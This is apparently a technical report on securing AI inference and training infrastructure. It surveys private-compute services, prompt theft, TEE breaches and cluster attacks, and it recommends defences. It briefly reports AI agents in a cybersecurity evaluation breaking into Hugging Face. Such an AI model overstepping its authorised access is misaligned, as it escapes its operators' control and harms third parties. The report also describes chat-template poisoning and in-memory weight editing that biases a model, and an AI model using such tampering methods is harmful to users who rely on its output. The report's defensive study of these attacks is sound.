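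The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had broken into three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attacker took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. These included requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it arrived, which deleting prompts afterwards does not prevent. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were flagged for zero data retention (ZDR).

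Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Sellers on an inference marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, turned on logging and collected customers' prompts. An unnamed Chinese AI lab's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to the lab's models, including about two-thirds of those marked zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection".

An opened link shows that something read the prompt, but not that anyone kept it. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted and logged links from some requests, including zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests, and had opened some of them. MiniMax also said it had found no sign of prompts reaching third parties. Another incident is harder to attribute to an automatic scanner. Twenty-four days after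 Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. The Hacker News concludes that this person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, though a stored copy of the link alone would also explain the post.

Gateways weaken ZDR promises further, because a ZDR promise binds the company that makes it, but every company along the route can see the prompt. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. Dragos found one router that quietly forwarded some of its traffic to the marketplace.

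Dragos can detect only thieves who use the bait, so there were at least three breaches. A provider that set off no alarms may still have had data stolen.

### What an iPhone checks before it sends a request

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes a service (PCC) for requests that are too demanding for the phone. The phone withholds the prompt until a server has passed attestation, just as the weight owner's key server withholds the key in key release.

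1. The phone obtains one-time credentials in advance. Apple checks that the device may use the service and signs the credentials "blind", without seeing them, so it can't later connect one to a person.
2. The phone contacts PCC through a relay run by another company. The relay knows the phone's internet address but can't read the request, and Apple receives the request without the address.
3. A load balancer proposes a small set of servers, without knowing who the user is.
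4. The phone checks each server's attestation. The certificate has to lead back to Apple, and the software has to appear in a public log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. The server that answers then deletes the request.

Hiding the user's identity also limits the damage from a compromised server. Suppose an attacker controls one of 1,000 servers and wants to read Alice's requests. If her requests were identifiable at the load balancer, the attacker might be able to steer them all to that server. Because they aren't, the attacker gets about one request in 1,000, from random users. To read most of Alice's requests, the attacker would have to take over most of the servers, and somebody would be far more likely to notice.

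PCC servers have no remote shell or interactive debugging tools, so Apple's administrators can't log in and look at the memory. Only logs and statistics that Apple specified in advance can leave a server. Each server also makes new storage keys whenever it restarts, which leaves any old data on its disk unreadable.

### What a public log can show

A software transparency log is a list that its operator can add to but can't secretly edit. After each addition, the operator publishes a hash that depends on every entry. Anyone who saved an earlier hash can check that the new list still contains all the old entries.

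If Apple, perhaps under a government order, wanted to install a version of PCC that copies prompts, phones would not use it until Apple had listed it in the log, where the entry would remain as evidence. This strongly deters secret changes. But Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind an entry, and someone must then find the malicious part.

The log also doesn't catch accidental bugs, because a buggy release is logged like any other. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* describes one such bug, CVE-2026-20685, in the first ordinary program that runs when a PCC server starts.

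Apple makes it easier for outsiders to look for bugs in Private Cloud Compute (PCC). MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes software that lets researchers start a PCC release in a virtual machine on a Mac, modify it, and send requests to demonstration models. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. The researchers who analyzed NVIDIA's confidential mode had nothing comparable and had to guess at much of the firmware.

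A virtual machine on a Mac can't show what a server in Apple's data centre is doing, though. Users have to rely on attestation for that, and in the original PCC, Apple made the chips, certified their keys and ran the servers. If Apple certified a false key, phones would accept it. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, partly addresses this risk by covering Apple's controls over the system that provisions PCC servers, from May 2025 to April 2026. A SOC 3 report is a short public summary that leaves out the auditor's individual tests, so readers have to trust the auditor's judgement.

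### Apple's service on Google's servers

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would go to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. The servers use Intel TDX and Google's Titan security chip. For these requests, Apple no longer makes the chips or controls the building, and it has to deal with the interposer attacks that researchers have demonstrated on TDX.

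The announcement describes three measures that should make those attacks harder. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in PCC, which can serve as a list of approved chips. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so forging Intel's report alone isn't enough. Apple also treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base and bars administrators from them. This is sensible because DDRop needs control of the host's software as well as an interposer.

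Apple hasn't explained how these checks fit together, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the phone would detect an interposer that a Google insider had fitted to a listed machine. Apple promised that later in 2026 it would publish more technical detail and give researchers access to live PCC servers in a research mode. It also said the Google version would reach its full set of protections gradually, during a summer preview.

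### The reviews of WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp's messages are encrypted from sender to recipient, so Meta's servers can't summarise them unless the user sends them somewhere in readable form. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promised a confidential environment for this that not even Meta could look into. The environment uses AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential mode. Fastly, a content-delivery company, runs the relay that hides users' addresses. Cloudflare keeps the transparency log, which covers the TEE images and hashes of the instructions given to the model, so outsiders can notice if Meta changes either. Because Cloudflare keeps the log, Meta can't rewrite it alone.

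The security company Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks reviewing WhatsApp's Private Processing before launch. Its *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues: 8 of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several of the serious ones.

| Gap | What an attacker could do |
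|---|---|
| The phone sent no nonce for the attestation report | Steal a TLS key from a TEE once, then replay the old report with it indefinitely |
| The TEE loaded some settings after the measurement | Use those settings to run malicious code without changing the measurement |
| The measurement left out the tables that describe the hardware to the guest system | Announce a fake device from the hypervisor and use it to read memory |
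| The patch check trusted the version number that the firmware reported, not the one in AMD's certificate | Pass off old, vulnerable firmware as patched |

These flaws come from the way Meta had combined the parts, not from AMD's or NVIDIA's chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this kind of problem an introduced risk. Two of the medium findings concern the relay and the anonymous credentials. If Meta could give one user a unique encryption key, it could recognise that user whenever the key came back, even without seeing the user's internet address.

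According to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026), Meta addressed all the issues the audit found before releasing the feature. Trail of Bits also reviewed the fixes, which makes the claim more credible than Meta's word alone.

A second security company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days reviewing the same service, according to its *Public Report* (2025). Its consultants mainly read snapshots of the source code taken at the start of the review, and did some testing in development environments. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 21 findings from NCC Group and 49 vulnerabilities in total. Calling them all vulnerabilities overstates the danger, since 12 of Trail of Bits' findings were only informational.

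The two reviews show that Meta's system had serious gaps and that experts could find them in a few months, but they are weaker evidence that no gaps remain. NCC Group (2025) writes that "no such review could ever be exhaustive", and Trail of Bits missed the relay attack on Meta's attested TLS that formal analysis later found. The service has also changed. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical white paper, reached its second version in March 2026 and its third in October 2026, long after the reviewers had finished. The log can alert outsiders to a new image, but someone still has to review the new code.

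### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute lets phones send requests to Gemini models in its cloud. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) lists a relay run by other companies, anonymous tokens, isolated virtual machines, memory encryption and a ban on shell access to the servers with TPUs. The ban matters because TPUs lacked a trusted execution environment, so once a request reaches a TPU, users depend on how Google has locked down its platform.

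NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a phased assessment of the architecture and then of selected components. Between April and September 2025, the reviewers found a timing side channel in the relay that could, under certain conditions, reveal who had sent a request. Google rated the risk as low because many people use the system at once, which adds noise to the timing. That reasoning is plausible for an attacker watching a busy relay, but the noise protects less well against someone who can observe the same user many times and average it out.

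The reviewers also found three problems in the attestation code, which Google was working to mitigate. They concluded overall that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing user data, unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose it. The system therefore offers good protection against a dishonest employee but no guarantee against the operator.

### Cohere's Model Vault

Apple, Meta and Google built their services for consumers, while the Canadian model developer Cohere launched one for businesses on 16 September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes the service, an encrypted version of Model Vault in which each customer gets a dedicated copy of Cohere's models. The service runs in a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and costs no more than the ordinary version.

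Kerner links the launch to customers' doubts about contractual promises, citing reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the company changed its data retention policy. A provider can change a policy much more easily than it can get past a check on the customer's own computer.

Intel's Trust Authority, an outside service, compares the virtual machine with registered measurements when the machine starts. Cohere says that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens once at start-up or for every request. A check only at start-up would not show that a later request had gone to a different server. Cohere also plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak data. Until then, customers can confirm that the approved program is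 running but can't inspect what it does. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* lists side channels among the remaining risks.

### When attackers got into private services

In November 2026, two smaller companies that sell TEE-based inference reported attacks. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, writes that Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter dropped. The attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, outside the TEE, and the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack.

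NEAR AI was using a TEE, but the flaw was in the software inside it. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an attacker ran code on one server and could have observed requests there on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The attacker got in through SGLang, the open-source program that served the models. SGLang has an administrative function for updating a model's weights that can run code contained in the data it receives. NEAR AI had not set a password for this function, and a bug in the company's own proxy let an outside request reach it.

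NEAR AI publishes its code and settings so that anyone can inspect them. The company teemoon, which makes an app for the service, had reviewed every software image since July. Miller reports that teemoon flagged the missing password in August and noted in September that the proxy was the only remaining barrier. But teemoon missed the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy, which the attacker combined.

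Venice, which resells private inference from NEAR AI and Phala, had a similar problem. The key for encrypting the answer travels outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrites it for each request. Someone inside Venice could therefore substitute their own key and read the answers. Volunteers had reviewed this code four times since March, including one review by Miller, without noticing the problem.

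These cases show that published code has not necessarily been reviewed. According to Miller, the only professional audit of the software behind these services was a 2025 review of dstack, the toolkit that both companies build on. Apple and Meta have paid for far more scrutiny. There are too few incidents to show that TEE services fail more often than ordinary ones, and a company that publishes its code makes its mistakes easier to find.

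### Protecting prompts and protecting weights

All of these services aim to protect the user's data, and only some of their parts would also help an owner keep model weights secret.

| Part of the design | Effect for the user's prompt | Effect for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Relay and anonymous credentials | Hide who sent it | None |
| Deleting data after each request | Limits what a later intruder finds | None |
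| No administrator access | Keeps staff from reading it on the server | Keeps staff from copying them from that server |
| TEE on processor and GPU | Hides it from the host | Hides them from the host while the model runs |
| Public software log | Reveals a secret change of software | Helps only if the key server also accepts nothing but reviewed versions |
| Key release for encrypted weights | None | Keeps stored copies unreadable until a server passes attestation |

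A company can make every prompt unreadable to its staff and still leave an unencrypted copy of the model in a storage folder. An outside review of a private AI service is therefore weak evidence about the security of the model's weights, unless it covered where the weights are stored and who holds the keys.

The stated goal of Cohere's *Security Model* is that nobody in the chain, including the company that supplied the model, can read prompts or answers. When the service runs on another company's cloud, the TEE should also hide Cohere's weights from that company while the model is running, but the stated goal doesn't cover them. By contrast, NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for running a developer's model on a customer's premises, in which the weights arrive fully encrypted and the developer keeps control of them.

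Apple's move to Google's data centres raises the same issue. In its announcement, Apple makes detailed promises about user data on those servers but none about the models that run there.

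## Recorded breaches and tests of AI training and serving infrastructure

The attacker who breached Phala got in through a monitoring dashboard, and the one who breached NEAR AI used an administrative function that had no password. Neither had to break a processor's encryption. A training cluster, where thousands of GPUs in many servers work on one model, has far more entry points like these.

### The parts of a training cluster

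| Part | What it does | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Assigns programs to servers | Run their own programs next to the model |
| Containers | Package each program with the libraries it needs | Take over the server if the separation fails |
| Shared storage | Holds training data, code and saved copies of the model | Copy or alter any of them |
| Network between servers | Carries partial results during training | Read the traffic and reach other servers |
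| Management controllers | Let administrators restart and update servers remotely | Install altered firmware, even while a server is off |
| Firmware | Starts each component before the operating system loads | Stay on the machine after someone reinstalls the operating system |
| Downloaded code and models | Supply much of the software and sometimes the starting weights | Get malicious code in without a break-in |

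Storage is the most direct route to the weights. During training, the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model that lets it resume after a fault. With a common training method, a checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per parameter, four for the weight and eight for two running averages that guide later updates. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is therefore about 12 TB, and the servers have to write it quickly, so a tight cap on traffic between servers and storage would stall training. The owner has to put the cap at the edge of the cluster instead, but a cap there doesn't hinder an intruder moving around inside.

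Management controllers are small computers built into servers. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 flaws in controller firmware and built nine working exploits. Attackers have also exploited CVE-2024-54085, which lets them bypass the login on AMI's MegaRAC SPx controller software over the network. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws in June 2025, reportedly the first for a management controller. The list doesn't name victims, so the entry doesn't show that an AI cluster was attacked.

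A TEE treats the controller as part of the untrusted host, so the controller should not be able to read protected memory. But a controller can install firmware, and the Fabricked attack on AMD processors starts with altered firmware.

### Which attacks become public

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. An owner who does notice may keep the theft secret, which is one reason RAND distrusted counts of known break-ins.

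A short list of known thefts is weak evidence of safety if owners miss or don't disclose most thefts. As an invented example, suppose owners detect one theft in five and disclose one in four of those they detect. One theft in 20 then becomes public, and if ten thefts have happened, the chance that none is public is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The record also overrepresents cases that are easily detected or made public. Stolen computing time shows up on a cloud bill, prosecutors publish their charges, and security companies publish the flaws they find, partly to attract customers. Espionage is underrepresented because a spy who quietly copies a checkpoint leaves none of these traces.

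### An engineer with legitimate access

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reports that he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

The documents described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, and included chip blueprints, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). They were designs rather than model weights. When the US Department of Justice first charged Ding in March 2024, it alleged that he had secretly been trying to go into business with Google's Chinese competitors.

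A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria upheld the theft counts, so half of the convictions announced in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* still stand.

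Each remaining count carries up to ten years in prison. The court had scheduled sentencing for 1 September. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". This should worry Google more than reassure it, because the engineer still kept uploading files for about 11 months. An agent trained and planted by a state would presumably be more careful.

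A TEE could not have prevented Ding's uploads, since engineers need to read the designs they work on. Filtering outgoing traffic might not have caught them either. The uploads went to Google's own cloud service, so a filter that blocked only outside services would have let them through. Google would have needed to distinguish an employee's personal account from a company one, or to notice how much he was copying.

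### Clusters open to the internet

Ray is an open-source framework, maintained by Anyscale, for running Python programs across many machines. Its Jobs interface runs submitted programs on the cluster and by default requires no password, so anyone who can reach it over the internet can run their own code there. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* gives the flaw, CVE-2023-48022, a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

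Anyscale disputes that this is a flaw, because Ray's documentation tells users to run Ray only inside a secured network. The interface is meant to run submitted code. But Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reports that some automatic scans miss the problem because it is disputed, and that some users hadn't read the warning.

The security software company Oligo reported the first wave of attacks in March 2024. Intruders had been on some machines for at least seven months. Many machines kept a history of typed commands, which could reveal passwords, keys and what else was on the machine.

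A second wave of attacks followed in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how attackers turned Ray clusters into a self-spreading botnet, a network of hijacked machines. They used malware written with a language model and installed cryptocurrency miners. Anyone with enough access to install a miner could also have copied any model weights the cluster's jobs could read.

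It is uncertain how many Ray servers attackers have compromised. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes Oligo as counting more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in 2025, up from a few thousand in 2024, but an exposed server has not necessarily been compromised. Oligo had also reported thousands of compromised servers in 2024. If both 2024 counts were right, attackers had broken into a large share of the exposed servers, so at least one count may be imprecise.

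Users of Ray 2.52.0 and later can require a secret token with each request, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023). The requirement is optional and applies only if users turn it on.

Running Ray inside a TEE would not have helped. The attacker's job would run inside the TEE too, where the weights are readable, and the startup measurements would still match.

### A container that reaches its host

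Containers on the same server normally share one operating system kernel, so they are less strongly isolated from each other than virtual machines are. A container that uses a GPU also needs access to the host's drivers. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides this access by running helper programs, called hooks, on the host while the container starts.

In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed that a hook in NVIDIA's container toolkit accepted settings from the container image. A customer could use those settings to make the hook load the customer's code, which then ran with full administrator rights on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* shows the whole attack in a three-line container definition. According to The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA warned that the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, could lead to data tampering and disclosure, and fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

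No theft is known to have resulted from the vulnerability recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*. The record includes a CISA assessment that found no exploitation as of 18 July 2025, but that was too soon after the disclosure to rule out later attacks.

Here a TEE would have helped protect the other customers on the server. In NVIDIA's description of confidential containers, each container's image is unpacked inside an encrypted virtual machine, and the host can't read the weights in the virtual machine's memory. As with the KVM flaw, an intruder who became administrator of the host should have found only ciphertext if the processor's firmware was up to date.

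An operator has to contain its own workloads as well as those of malicious customers. In July 2026, according to the evaluator METR, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. TEEs are of little use against this danger because they protect a workload from its host, not the other way round.

### Hidden instructions in a stored model

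An attacker can change how a model behaves without altering its weights. Researchers at Oasis Security demonstrated this in August 2026 with NVIDIA's NemoClaw, software for running AI agents. Cross (2026) explains in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* how a malicious web page could reach Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer.

Ollama can reject requests from unfamiliar websites, but on Windows, NemoClaw made it listen on a wider network address, where this check could fail. An attacker could then use a technique called DNS rebinding. The victim's browser loads a page from the attacker's server, and the attacker then points the page's domain name to the victim's computer. The browser still treats the server and the computer as the same website, so it lets the page send commands to Ollama.

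The researchers used it to rewrite a model's chat template, the fixed text that Ollama wraps around each conversation before the model processes it. Instructions hidden there affect every later conversation and are invisible to the agent software.

NVIDIA has patched the flaw, CVE-2026-65105, which eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) rates as high in severity. The attack was a demonstration, and nobody lost data. Updating NemoClaw probably doesn't repair an already altered template, so a user who suspects an attack should also replace the stored model.

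A TEE would have let this through, because Ollama itself made the change in response to a request it accepted.

### Changing a model after it has loaded

On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published the results of a test with NVIDIA. According to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), the test showed that compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it.

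Eclypsium argues that after a server has verified a model and loaded it into memory, any component with enough privileges can change the weights without the earlier check detecting it. In one example, the researchers altered the weights, which affected the information the model gave, according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, describes the possible answers as faulty and dangerous.

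In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) identifies the host machine as the easiest target. He also quotes Eclypsium's most worrying scenario, in which a subtle change biases a model towards "weakening certificate validation" or choosing unsafe software components. A company that used such a model to write code might build the weaknesses into its own products.

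Anyone with full control of a conventional server can write to its memory, and so can almost certainly alter a model running on it. Subtle sabotage is harder, because the altered model must behave normally except in chosen situations. In the GPUHammer experiments, a flipped bit either ruined the model or did almost nothing.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, tested a more precise method called Rank-One Model Editing. It treats a matrix W inside the model as a kind of lookup table, which turns an input k (roughly, a subject such as a city) into an output (facts about that subject). To replace the output with a false one, v*, the attacker changes the matrix. In simplified form:

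W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v*. Any input at right angles to k gives the same output as before, so answers on unrelated subjects mostly stay the same.

In a laboratory test, a malicious Python module edited a model directly in GPU memory and corrupted its answers. The model file on disk didn't change, so its hash would still match. Security tools that watch only the main processor can also miss an edit made by the GPU.

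Both companies sell products for the problem they demonstrated. Stojaczyk and Tinoco's company, Stealthium, offers a sensor that traces each GPU command to the Python code that issued it, but its method for detecting the changed weights is still in development. Eclypsium (2025) sells monitoring for AI hardware and belongs to an NVIDIA startup programme, and NVIDIA also sells security features. In Eclypsium's favour, its researchers found the management-controller flaw that CISA later listed as exploited. Neither test is evidence that anyone has altered a model in a running service.

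A TEE should block an edit that comes from the host if its isolation holds. It would not block Stealthium's malicious module, which runs in the same program as the model. Attestation would reveal the module only if the software the owner approved did not include it. If the module had arrived in a poisoned package before the owner built and approved the image, the measurement would match the approved one.

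### Defences for the whole cluster

OpenAI's list of six security practices, as summarised by Eclypsium, puts trusted computing for accelerators first and isolating networks and customers second. Ding, the Ray attacks and the NemoClaw demonstration all got past the kind of barrier a TEE provides, which is a good reason to give isolation and access control at least equal weight. NIST's May 2026 guidance for high-performance clusters is similarly broad and adapts 60 general security controls to machines that may run AI.

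#### Limiting what each person and program can do

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their task requires. A training job needs its own dataset and somewhere to save its results, but not the passwords to another team's checkpoints. If an attacker hijacks a job limited in this way, the owner loses computing time and perhaps one model. Least privilege would have limited Ding to documents for his own projects, although he may have needed many of the documents he took.

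Two-person approval suits rare and dangerous actions, such as exporting weights or adding a loader's measurement to the key server's list. An owner can enforce it with Shamir's secret sharing. A computer hides a key s in the line f(x) = s + ax, where a is random, and gives each of three managers one point on the line. Any two managers can recover s by combining their points, but a single point is equally consistent with every possible key. For example, in arithmetic modulo 11 with s = 7 and a = 4, the shares f(1), f(2) and f(3) are 0, 4 and 8. The first two managers can calculate s = 2f(1) − f(2) = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11.

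The managers should combine their shares inside a protected device, because otherwise whoever runs the calculation gets the whole key. The scheme stops one bribed manager, but not two who cooperate. It would not have stopped Ding, because no engineering team could work if every document needed a second signature.

#### Separating networks

Network separation would have been the most direct defence against the Ray attacks. The owner puts the scheduler on an internal network that staff can reach only through a gateway with a login, and the management controllers on a separate one. An attacker who takes over a training job then can't reach the controllers to install firmware.

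Outgoing connections need limits too. The attackers in the 2025 wave distributed their malware through GitLab, a public site for sharing code. A cluster limited to approved addresses could not have fetched it unless GitLab was one of them. Researchers constantly need new packages, so the owner of such a cluster has to assign someone to review them and keep the reviewed copies on an internal server.

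#### Checking machines before they get work

Measured boot, the startup hashing described earlier for attestation, is useful for every server in a cluster. Before the scheduler assigns work to a server, a checking service can compare the server's measurements with an approved list and reject the server if its firmware has changed. Eclypsium points out that operators of shared clusters also need to validate firmware between jobs, because one customer could leave altered firmware for the next.

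These checks may not cover the management controller's own firmware unless the operator includes it in the list. They also can't detect the edits to running models that Eclypsium and Stealthium demonstrated, because those edits happen after startup.

#### Safer files and signed models

Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding saved objects. Those instructions can call almost any function, so opening a malicious file can run an attacker's code. The safetensors format avoids this because a program can load the file without executing anything in it. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists the name, type, shape and position of each array, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. Those numbers can still come from a sabotaged model.

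To sign a model, its developer hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. The server that loads the model recomputes the hashes and refuses any file that doesn't match. A provenance record can also list the code, data and machines used to produce the model. G7 guidance on such ingredient lists for AI covers seven groups of information, including datasets, infrastructure and security properties, according to Cyber Security News.

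In the NemoClaw demonstration, a signature over the weights alone would have stayed valid, because only the template changed. The manifest therefore has to include templates and settings, and the server has to check it every time it loads the model. A signature also cannot reveal poisoned training data or a dishonest employee with access to the signing key.

A TEE can strengthen this check. If the owner builds the check into an attested loader, the host can't switch it off, and the key server can withhold the decryption key from any loader that lacks it. The loader could also periodically hash the weights in GPU memory, which would detect an edit like Stealthium's but not sabotage of the GPU's arithmetic library, as in GPUBreach.
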